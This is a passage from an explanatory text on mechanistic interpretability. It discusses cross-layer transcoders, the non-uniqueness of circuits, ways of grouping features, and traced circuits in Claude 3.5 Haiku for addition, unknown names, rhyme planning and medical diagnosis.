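$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

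$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. Otherwise, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only when both pairs differ. The model therefore needs two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but when the penalty on active features was strong enough, it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the pairs didn't differ, and cancelled the corresponding values. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Deleting the second-layer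 neuron from the original model removes the answer, yet a graph built from this CLT has nothing in the second layer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model did learn the second step.

The CLT's training loss encourages an active early feature to write to later layers as well, whether or not the original model works that way. The penalty for a feature depends on the joint length of its decoder vectors. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, so compared with a feature that writes to one layer, a feature that writes to four incurs at most twice the penalty, while four separate features would incur four times as much.

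Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. On GPT-2 small, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders in a similar way. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers, while in graphs from per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers.

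This pattern doesn't prove that the CLT skipped anything, because a CLT is supposed to replace a chain of repeated features with one early feature, which also moves contributions to the early layers. The Gemma comparison used transcoders from different groups, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, which permits people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of software. The per-layer transcoders contain features that are active in lists of present-tense verbs and promote another present-tense verb. When the researchers set these features to −0.7 times their normal values, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up, so the features aren't specific to the memorised text. The researchers found no equivalent in the CLT, whose graph shows little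 more than a lookup from the words of the licence to "sell".

According to the per-layer graph, Gemma uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction from memory, whereas according to the CLT graph it only recites from memory. The interventions support the first account, since they changed the model's output through features that the CLT doesn't have. But they show only that the verb features can affect the output, and the researchers accept that the per-layer transcoders could be adding structure elsewhere in the graph that isn't in the model.

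One reply to this objection is that a CLT can use a lookup table for a model with 16 possible inputs, but a language model has far too many inputs to list. The Dallas graph also shows that CLTs don't always skip steps, because it includes Texas. But the graph's shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" is what a skipped step would look like. It might be a real association in Haiku, or the CLT might have turned part of a longer calculation into a direct connection. The swap supports the route through Texas but doesn't test the shortcut.

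The researchers recommend comparing CLT graphs with per-layer graphs and checking whether the original model depends on the intermediate steps that a graph omits. They also propose changing the training loss so that it penalizes a feature separately for each layer the feature writes to, though they had not tested this. Another researcher tried the change informally on Qwen 3 and found that it made little difference to how the active features were distributed across layers.

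### A known mechanism as a test case

Another way to check a CLT is to apply it to a behaviour that researchers have already explained by other means. Goodfire did this with GPT-2 and the sentence about a war that began in 1711. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied the task in 2023 and found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, traced the sentence, and picked the features with the strongest arrows to the likely answers. It then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years and calculated which numbers each feature promoted. If the CLT had found the known mechanism, the promoted numbers should have increased with the starting year.

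Some of the most influential features didn't behave like this. One promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could support 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another was useful only when the starting year was 1711. Goodfire also found features with no counterpart in the earlier study, including one that promoted even numbers after odd ones and was active in phrases such as "pros and cons". One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task.

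The narrow features look more like lookup-table entries than the earlier study's neurons do, which fits the concern about CLTs. However, Goodfire chose the features from a single sentence, and features selected over many starting years might have given a cleaner picture. Goodfire also measured what each feature writes in isolation, using a method developed for ordinary transformers rather than CLTs. It didn't intervene on the features, so its results show that two descriptions of GPT-2 differ, but not which is more faithful. The results are encouraging for feature discovery, because Goodfire used the CLT to find relevant features without the laborious experiments that the earlier study needed.

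### Several circuits for one behaviour

The tests so far assume that there is a single correct circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual standards for a good explanation pick out only one circuit. They trained tiny networks on logical tasks, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

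Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and even for one circuit, there were several consistent ways to interpret its neurons. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has a value of 0, 1 or 2. Two interpretations fit this neuron perfectly. It detects whether at least one input is true if any value above 0.5 counts as "true", or whether both are if only values above 1.5 count.

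Méloux and colleagues then tried the opposite approach. They started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. They counted a match only if changing those neurons affected the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm, the same idea as swapping Texas for California. Several incompatible algorithms passed with perfect scores, and a single algorithm could match several different groups of neurons.

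The result shows that passing an intervention test doesn't prove that a circuit has no rival. The networks were very small, though, and the result doesn't show that the Dallas circuit has one. Méloux and colleagues discuss a possible reply, that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. That may be enough for correcting a known fault. It is less satisfactory for predicting how a model will behave in a new situation, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the next one. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria, and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

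Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a milder form of the same problem in real language models. They used the ACDC algorithm to trace how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a sequence they have already seen. Given "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should predict "D". They varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed set. Three runs for each model and condition produced 75 circuits.

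The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't establish that the models copy rare words by a special method. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within one band also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

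The likely reason is that the models contain redundant routes. ACDC deletes connections one at a time, so when either of two routes is sufficient, a small difference in the data can determine which one remains. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. However, their circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the models may still treat rare tokens differently at the level of features. They suggest tracing a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

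### How the test affects the score

Researchers often judge a task circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance is left. Let $m(C)$ be the performance of the circuit, $m(M)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with every component disabled. A common score for faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

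It is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than nothing.

The score depends on how researchers disable the components outside the circuit. They can set a component's activation to zero, replace it with its average, or copy it from another prompt. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit. If replacing every component's activation with its average brings the difference to 0, the circuit recovers 3 of the 4 points, a score of 0.75. If the researchers instead copy activations from prompts that call for the opposite answer, the difference with everything disabled might be −4. A circuit that still achieves 3 then recovers 7 of 8 points, a score of 0.875. In practice, the circuit's own performance also changes with the method, so the gap between the two scores can be larger or smaller.

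In 2024, Miller and colleagues warned that scores of this kind are very sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers disable components. One such choice is whether to disable whole components or individual connections. Suppose a search keeps two of the twenty connections leading out of an attention head. Many studies then test the circuit with all twenty in place, because they disable only the heads that the search left out entirely. When Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that the search had selected, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower. Testing whole components can therefore make a circuit look almost complete when much of the computation happens in connections outside it.

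Optimizing the method for a high score is also risky. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* studied models trained to have few connections. It found signs that a pruning method designed to produce small circuits with good task performance misrepresented how the models worked.

The MIB benchmark makes methods easier to compare by testing them all on the same tasks and models. Makou and colleagues report that the best average result on it came from attribution patching with gradients from several points, which Marks and colleagues also used. A benchmark like this can show that one search method recovers a model's performance with fewer connections than another, but it gives no basis for choosing between circuits that perform equally well, such as those that Makou and colleagues found in the Pythia models.

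## How groups of features work together

The experiments on the Dallas prompt changed supernodes, groups of features that play the same role on a prompt, rather than single features.

### Why one feature is rarely enough

A single feature is usually too narrow to represent a whole step in a model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and features tended to be less general in larger CLTs.

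Researchers call this feature splitting. Each narrow feature may well represent something real, such as one kind of context in which "during" is likely, but someone who asks why Haiku wrote "during" probably wants to know about the general category. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a general feature for U.S. cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles, so a researcher who relied on it would miss both.

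A smaller CLT would have broader features but capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep the large CLT and group its features afterwards.

### Grouping features by hand

To build a supernode, a researcher groups features that are active in similar texts, promote similar words or have similar incoming and outgoing arrows. Which similarity matters most depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

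Grouping features leaves a lot to judgement. When the researchers traced "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in the 18-layer model, one of their groups contained a feature for the name "Michael Jordan", features for "Michael" and for other celebrities, and some features that respond both to Jordan and to unrelated things. One of these was more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The researchers included it because only its response to Jordan mattered on this prompt. That seems reasonable, but it means a group's label can make its features seem much more specific than they are.

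The labels of individual features can also be wrong. Addition features are unusually easy to label, because researchers can record a feature's activity on every sum of two numbers below 100. But when Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from ordinary text examples alone, they made many mistakes. For instance, they labelled a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as a feature for any sum that ends in 5. They expect the problem to be worse for less clear-cut concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal.

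Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to judge. They tried to group features automatically by clustering those with similar decoder vectors or similar arrows, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Grouping by hand makes it harder to tell whether a mechanism is general, because different members of the same category may be active on different prompts.

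### Grouping by what features do

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both the grouping and the labelling in *ADAG*. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and used its neurons as nodes, but their method can also group transcoder features.

A neuron's attribution profile describes its role on a prompt with two lists of numbers. The first records how much each token of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation. The second records how much the neuron contributes to the logit of each likely next token. Researchers usually label neurons from the words around the point where the neurons are most active, but this can miss a lot. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

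Two neurons belong together if both of their lists are similar. Let $a$ be the cosine similarity of their input lists and $c$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The combined similarity is the harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

The harmonic mean of $a$ and $c$ is high only if both are high. If $a$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons that both depend on the word "Dallas" get a score of zero if one raises the logit of "Austin" and the other lowers it. Grouping them would be a mistake, because their effects would partly cancel whenever someone changed the group.

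The researchers average this score over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, then use a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups. They must choose the number of groups themselves. With 64 groups on a set of questions about state capitals, essentially no pairs of neurons in the same group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% of pairs for k-means, a standard clustering method.

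Finally, a language model proposes labels for each group, another model predicts the group's profile from each label, and the label that gives the best predictions is kept. On eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the automatic labels predicted the input lists about as well as a human expert's labels (correlations of 0.77 versus 0.78) and the output lists better (0.81 versus 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because it generated twenty candidates for each label and only the highest-scoring one was used.

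Arora and colleagues tested the groups by switching them off one at a time. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off most groups made little difference, but without a group labelled "capital city first token", the most likely answer became "Texas", at 93%. Without a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 53%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22%.

They also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers to the basic version. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activation of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Switching off the "pills" neurons also made 21% of the answers incoherent, up from 5%. These results suggest that automatic grouping can find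 sets of neurons with a large and specific effect, even in a case that nobody had analysed by hand.

### Grouping by what features mean

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried something simpler, which was to give a language model a description of every feature and ask it to sort them. They made graphs for Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders and used GPT-5 mini for each step:

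1. Describe each feature in the pruned graph from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
2. Propose groups for the 50 most influential features, leaving out any that seem irrelevant to the prompt.
3. Assign the remaining features to these groups in batches of 50, adding a new group only in rare cases.
4. Review the result, merge equivalent groups, drop irrelevant ones and move misplaced features.

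GPT-5 mini has instructions to separate features that represent a concept from features that promote the word for it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" would be different groups. Annotating a small graph costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with 585 features costs about 60 cents. A person may need one to two hours to annotate a graph.

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human-made groups on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated. In the feature test, a language model reads a description of a group and has to pick, from ten feature descriptions, the one that describes a member of the group. In the text test, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate members of the group.

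| Grouping | Features per group | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The text test is more informative than the feature test, and it shows hardly any difference between human and automatic groups. The feature test favours the automatic groups because it uses the same kind of descriptions that GPT-5 mini sorted to make them, whereas the people who made the human groups didn't work from those descriptions. Both tests measure only whether a group makes sense to a language model, and a group that makes sense may still not contribute to the answer.

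Patel and colleagues therefore also ran the method on 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about U.S. states and half about countries. It found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. Suppressing this group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activation made it more likely. But on arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known mechanism. The method also ignores where in the prompt a feature is active, which layer it is in and what it connects to.

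The two methods can divide the same circuit differently. Arora and colleagues' results for the Dallas question include the "Dallas Texas" group but no separate group for Texas, so the intermediate step is hard to see. One likely reason is that neurons for Dallas and for Texas both depend on the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", which gives them similar attribution profiles. Sorting by meaning separates Dallas from Texas, but it could also separate features that have different meanings but the same function, such as those in the Michael Jordan group.

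### Parallel work in addition

A diagram of supernodes suggests that each group of features has a different function and passes its results to other groups. If so, disabling one group should disrupt a particular part of the model's output and leave the other groups' functions intact. Three circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku show how far this is true.

In the first example, Haiku adds 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths from the numbers to the answer. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding the two, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

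Neither path is enough by itself. The rough path can't tell 92 from 95, and the last-digit path can't tell 95 from 25. Together they settle the answer, because 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. (This is not the method that Haiku describes when someone asks how it got the answer.)

The features that combine two particular inputs, such as a 6 and a 9, work like entries in a lookup table. The model needs them because a feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers can't recognise a sum in general. Before its threshold, such a feature has the value

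$$h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + k$$

where $u(a)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(b)$ that of the second, and $k$ a constant. Suppose the feature should be active whenever the sum is 5, which includes 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The formula implies that

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both values on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. A feature for one specific pair of digits avoids this problem, and a later feature can then collect all the pairs that give the same result. The division of labour in this circuit is therefore partly a consequence of how limited each feature is.

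Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by setting one supernode at a time to the negative of its normal value. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the later features on the last-digit path weakened too, but the feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was what adding 9 to 9 would give. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the rough path but did not affect the last-digit path.

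The experiments support the claim that the two paths are separate better than they support any account of what Haiku does when one of them fails. The 98 could mean that Haiku replaced the missing 6 with another 9, but then suppressing the 9 should make it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, and it answered 91. The researchers warn against taking such patterns too seriously.

Other models also seem to add by combining several rough methods. Nikankin and colleagues had already described this as a "bag of heuristics", and Ameisen and colleagues note that their own graphs also show how the heuristics connect. Arora and colleagues found similar groups of neurons in Llama when it added 18 and 24, including one for sums near 42 and one for even sums. However, switching off or doubling any single group never changed Llama's most likely answer, and the probability of 42 never fell below 70%. The researchers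 had divided the neurons into 256 groups, so each group was small, and switching a group off is a milder change than reversing it. Still, the result suggests that many groups contribute to the answer and none is essential.

### Opposition between known and unknown names

In the second circuit, one group of features suppresses another. Lindsey and colleagues use the name Michael Batkin as an example of someone the model doesn't know. When a user asks Haiku which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says it has no record of such a person. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

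The graph for the Batkin question suggests that Haiku tends to refuse by default, rather than only when it detects a problem. A group of "can't answer" features receives input directly from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so these features seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features related to sport push Haiku to name a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

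The conversation format seems to matter. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, it wrote "Pickleball". This makes sense for a model that learned to predict text, because the name of a sport nearly always follows such a phrase. Developers then train the model further to avoid made-up answers when it acts as an assistant.

On the Jordan question, features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. An ordinary attribution graph would not have shown this inhibition, because it includes only active features and the "can't answer" features are inactive here. The researchers found the inhibition by comparing the two questions and adding the "can't answer" features to the Jordan graph. This works if they already suspect which features are missing. Nobody has a good way to search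 the millions of inactive features for those that would have been active without inhibition.

Interventions mostly confirmed the circuit, which is probably real but incomplete. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names on the Jordan question was not enough to make Haiku refuse. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

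It also suggests how some made-up answers come about. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active, but more weakly. When the researchers inhibited them enough, Haiku declined to answer. It seems that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name and that this suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though Haiku didn't know his papers.

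Like members of a team, these groups have different jobs, but their effects oppose each other. The Karpathy case also shows that passing a signal between groups can go wrong. The signal that reaches the "can't answer" features indicates only that the name is familiar, not that the model knows the answer.

### Preparation for a rhyme

In the third circuit, one group of features produces a result long before another group uses it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

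The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". These features then helped to produce "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to start the second line without a plan and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

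To check whether position mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature at different tokens, one at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

The planned word also influences the words that lead up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote a group of features for comparisons, which in turn promote "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku replaced "like" with a word that suited a line ending in "habit".

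Lindsey and colleagues then tried this on a random sample of 25 poems, activating a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for instance, Haiku wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" in one version and "a lone white rabbit" in the other. Neither word rhymes with "light", so the activated feature overrode the rhyme. The experiment shows that these features can control how a line ends. The evidence that Haiku normally uses them to prepare a rhyme comes from the graph, in which the sound features activate them.

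The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the CLT may lack features for some of the planned words. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations, so it's unclear how often Haiku plans.

Patel and colleagues found a possible case of planning in ordinary prose. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model select ten for closer reading, and judged two to be interesting. In one, the text described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and Gemma 2 2B continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features may reflect a plan to name the river, or just what "North Fork" usually refers to. Patel and colleagues present no intervention on this example to test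 which explanation is right.

### Where the comparison with a team breaks down

The comparison to a team captures how these circuits divide labour and how later groups depend on earlier ones, but it is misleading about how the groups come to work together. People in a team usually know what they are trying to achieve, and someone may be in charge. A feature's activation depends only on whether the input at its own position exceeds its threshold. In the Jordan example, the "can't answer" features become inactive because the negative contributions to their input outweigh the positive ones. No part of the model has to weigh the arguments for answering and refusing. The connection strengths set during training are enough to coordinate the groups.

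Some features have wide influence over others. The "rabbit" features affect several words of a line, and they come closest to controlling the other features in these examples. Lindsey and colleagues found another example in the code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which Haiku completes with 27. Features for adding 4 and 5 push Haiku to write "9", while features for the type of expression indicate that more steps remain, so later features use the 9 in the multiplication. All of these features act on others in the ordinary way, by adding to the residual stream, and the addition and Jordan circuits work without any features of such wide influence.

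The same feature can also work in many different groups. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active in many texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation begins at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. In a business table, costs rise by $8,970 each month and the latest entry is $26,880, so the next should start with 35.

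A surprising case is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku predicts the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. This circuit includes features for the journal's founding date, which have no role in computing 36 + 59. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku changed the year to 1998. The feature for adding 6 and 9 therefore does the same small job in circuits that otherwise have little in common, so it doesn't serve a single purpose or always work with the same features.

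A team also exists whether or not anyone draws a diagram of it, whereas a supernode depends on which features the analyst chooses to group together. For the same model and the same sum, 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues describe a single rough path, while Ameisen and colleagues divide it into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision path.

Automatic methods don't remove the choice of how to group features. Arora and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how distinct their groups were. The score is 1 when groups are completely separate and about 0 when they overlap. With 64 groups, their chosen method scored 0.19, and the best of the nine methods they compared scored 0.27, so the neurons don't fall neatly into groups, at least by this measure of similarity. Intervening on a supernode can show that its features jointly affect the answer, but not that they form a natural unit, because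 a slightly larger or smaller group might have passed the same test.

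## A medical diagnosis traced step by step

In differential diagnosis, doctors consider which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms, then choose questions and tests that rule some of them out. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a small task of this kind and traced how it chose what to ask next. As in the Dallas example, the circuit contains an intermediate step that the text never mentions. But here several pieces of evidence lead to that step, and features for an alternative diagnosis are active at the same time.

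### The patient and the question

The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt allows one more question and ends with "we should ask whether she's experiencing". Haiku's most likely completion is "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine).

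Both are signs of preeclampsia, a condition in which a pregnant woman develops high blood pressure, usually after the 20th week. It can damage organs such as the kidneys and liver. Doctors consider a reading above 140/90 high in pregnancy, and this patient's is well above that. The liver lies in the upper right abdomen, so preeclampsia would also explain the pain and the enzyme results. Blurred vision or seeing flashing lights can mean the condition is becoming severe.

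The gallbladder lies in the same area, so the pain, nausea and enzymes could come from a biliary disorder (a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts), such as cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Such a disorder wouldn't normally explain the blood pressure.

Haiku could have given the right answer without representing any diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe two possible routes to the answer. On the direct route, words like "gestation" and "headache" promote "visual disturbances" because all these terms often occur together in medical texts. On the indirect route, the patient's symptoms activate a representation of preeclampsia, which then promotes other symptoms of the condition.

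### From symptoms to diagnosis to answer

The attribution graph contains the indirect route, which begins with features for pregnancy, pain in the upper right abdomen, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. Together, these activate features for preeclampsia, which then activate features for symptoms that would support the diagnosis, including Haiku's two most likely answers. The patient's symptoms also activate features for biliary disorders.

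The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt. Some features in the preeclampsia group are most active on the word itself in other texts, some on descriptions of its symptoms, and some throughout any text about the condition. Lindsey and colleagues put them all in one supernode because each indicates preeclampsia. The features for the word are the best evidence that Haiku has gone beyond the description of the patient, because a feature that responds to symptoms of preeclampsia might be active just because the prompt lists some of them.

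The pregnancy features have by far the strongest arrows to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features, and the features for the other symptoms have weaker arrows. This order makes medical sense because preeclampsia occurs only during pregnancy or soon after birth, and high blood pressure is part of its definition, while headaches and nausea have many causes.

However, the model would also produce this ranking if its preeclampsia features activated whenever a pregnant woman was ill. A pregnant patient with gallstones and normal blood pressure would be a better test, because those features should be weak or inactive if the model relies on more than pregnancy and illness. The strength of the arrows on the original prompt doesn't show whether the remaining contributions would still push the features above their thresholds without high blood pressure.

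Lindsey and colleagues tested the next part of the path by inhibiting the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself. The features for associated symptoms became inactive, and Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disorders. As in the Dallas experiments, the new answer is the better evidence, because Haiku should still have answered "visual disturbances" if it had used only the direct route. The preeclampsia features therefore affect the answer, although the direct route may also contribute.

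The change to "decreased appetite" also suggests that the model relied on the biliary diagnosis once the preeclampsia features were inhibited. The evidence for this is weaker, because many illnesses that cause nausea also reduce appetite, and the experiment changed only the preeclampsia features. To show that the biliary features produced the new answer, researchers would have to inhibit them too and check whether "decreased appetite" disappeared.

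### What a single active feature would show

Researchers can find features for individual diseases without tracing a circuit. For example, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used medical text to train sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, an open Google model, and found a feature for infectious mononucleosis. One text that activates it describes a positive Paul Bunnell test, a blood test for the disease. The feature's label scored 1.00, the maximum, in an automated evaluation.

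Finding an equally well-labelled preeclampsia feature active on the prompt about the pregnant woman would show that Haiku represents a condition that neither the prompt nor the answer names. But it wouldn't show whether blood pressure helped activate the feature, or whether the feature influenced Haiku's question. Features for biliary disorders were active too, so a list of active features would include both diagnoses without showing which one led to "visual disturbances".

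Inhibiting the feature would show whether it affects the answer, but it would not show how the feature interacts with others, as was also true of the Kobe Bryant features. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* similarly notes that sparse autoencoders in medical uses describe single layers rather than the whole process from question to answer.

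The circuit shows the missing connections, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge. For instance, if the patient's age had been the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, the answer would have been the same, but a doctor would have had good reason to distrust it.

### Three further patients

Lindsey and colleagues traced three more prompts of this kind. They report graphs for these but no interventions, so the evidence is weaker than in the preeclampsia case.

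A 35-year-old woman has had a severe headache at the back of her head since she was at the gym that morning. It is worse than her usual headaches, ibuprofen hasn't helped, and she feels sick and dizzy. Haiku suggests asking about neck stiffness, which could point to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke caused by bleeding around the brain. In the graph, the headache features activate features for sudden, severe headaches and for subarachnoid haemorrhage, and these promote the word "neck".

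The graph also includes features for symptoms of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. These features receive input from the headache and haemorrhage features, although meningitis is not a likely diagnosis for this patient. Meningitis also causes a stiff neck, so an association with the wrong disease could support the right answer, and a doctor who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect this.

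The next patient is a 24-year-old woman who has recently returned from a college dormitory and has a sudden severe headache, confusion, a fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The obvious diagnosis is meningitis, which can spread easily in dormitories. Haiku's suggested question is whether she has a rash, which some forms of bacterial meningitis cause. Features for neck stiffness and pain activate the meningitis features, which promote "rash". This path has the same structure as the one through preeclampsia, but the case is an easy test because a stiff neck is one of the best-known signs of meningitis.

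The last case, and the hardest to explain, is a 45-year-old man who has become increasingly tired and short of breath over a month and whose ankles swell by the evening. These symptoms suggest heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the body. Haiku suggests asking about chest pain, which is a good question because severe chest pain is more typical of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply that can be immediately life-threatening.

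The heart failure features receive input from features for swollen ankles and shortness of breath, as they should. They also promote features for coughing and other respiratory symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome are also active, but they receive only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, so it isn't clear why Haiku represents this diagnosis. The features for both diagnoses, together with more general features for heart and circulation problems, promote "chest".

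Lindsey and colleagues can't tell from this graph whether Haiku compares how likely chest pain is under the two diagnoses, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome affects its choice. Haiku's written explanation mentions the danger, but a model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable evidence of how it chose.

### Naming a symptom or comparing diagnoses

A model can produce sensible questions without comparing diagnoses. Suppose the feature groups for two diagnoses have activations of 3 and 2, and each group adds its activation to the logit of every symptom its disease can cause. A symptom of both diseases has 5 added to its logit, while a symptom of only the more likely disease has 3 added. The model would produce a question about the shared symptom, even though the answer would do little to distinguish the two diseases. A doctor trying to distinguish them would usually ask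 about the symptom that only one of them causes.

In the chest pain graph, both diagnoses promote the same answer, as they would if the model simply added up the support for each symptom. But the model could still be comparing the diagnoses in a part of the computation that the graph doesn't capture. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could write cases in which the symptom with the most total support doesn't help distinguish the diagnoses, and see which symptom the model outputs.

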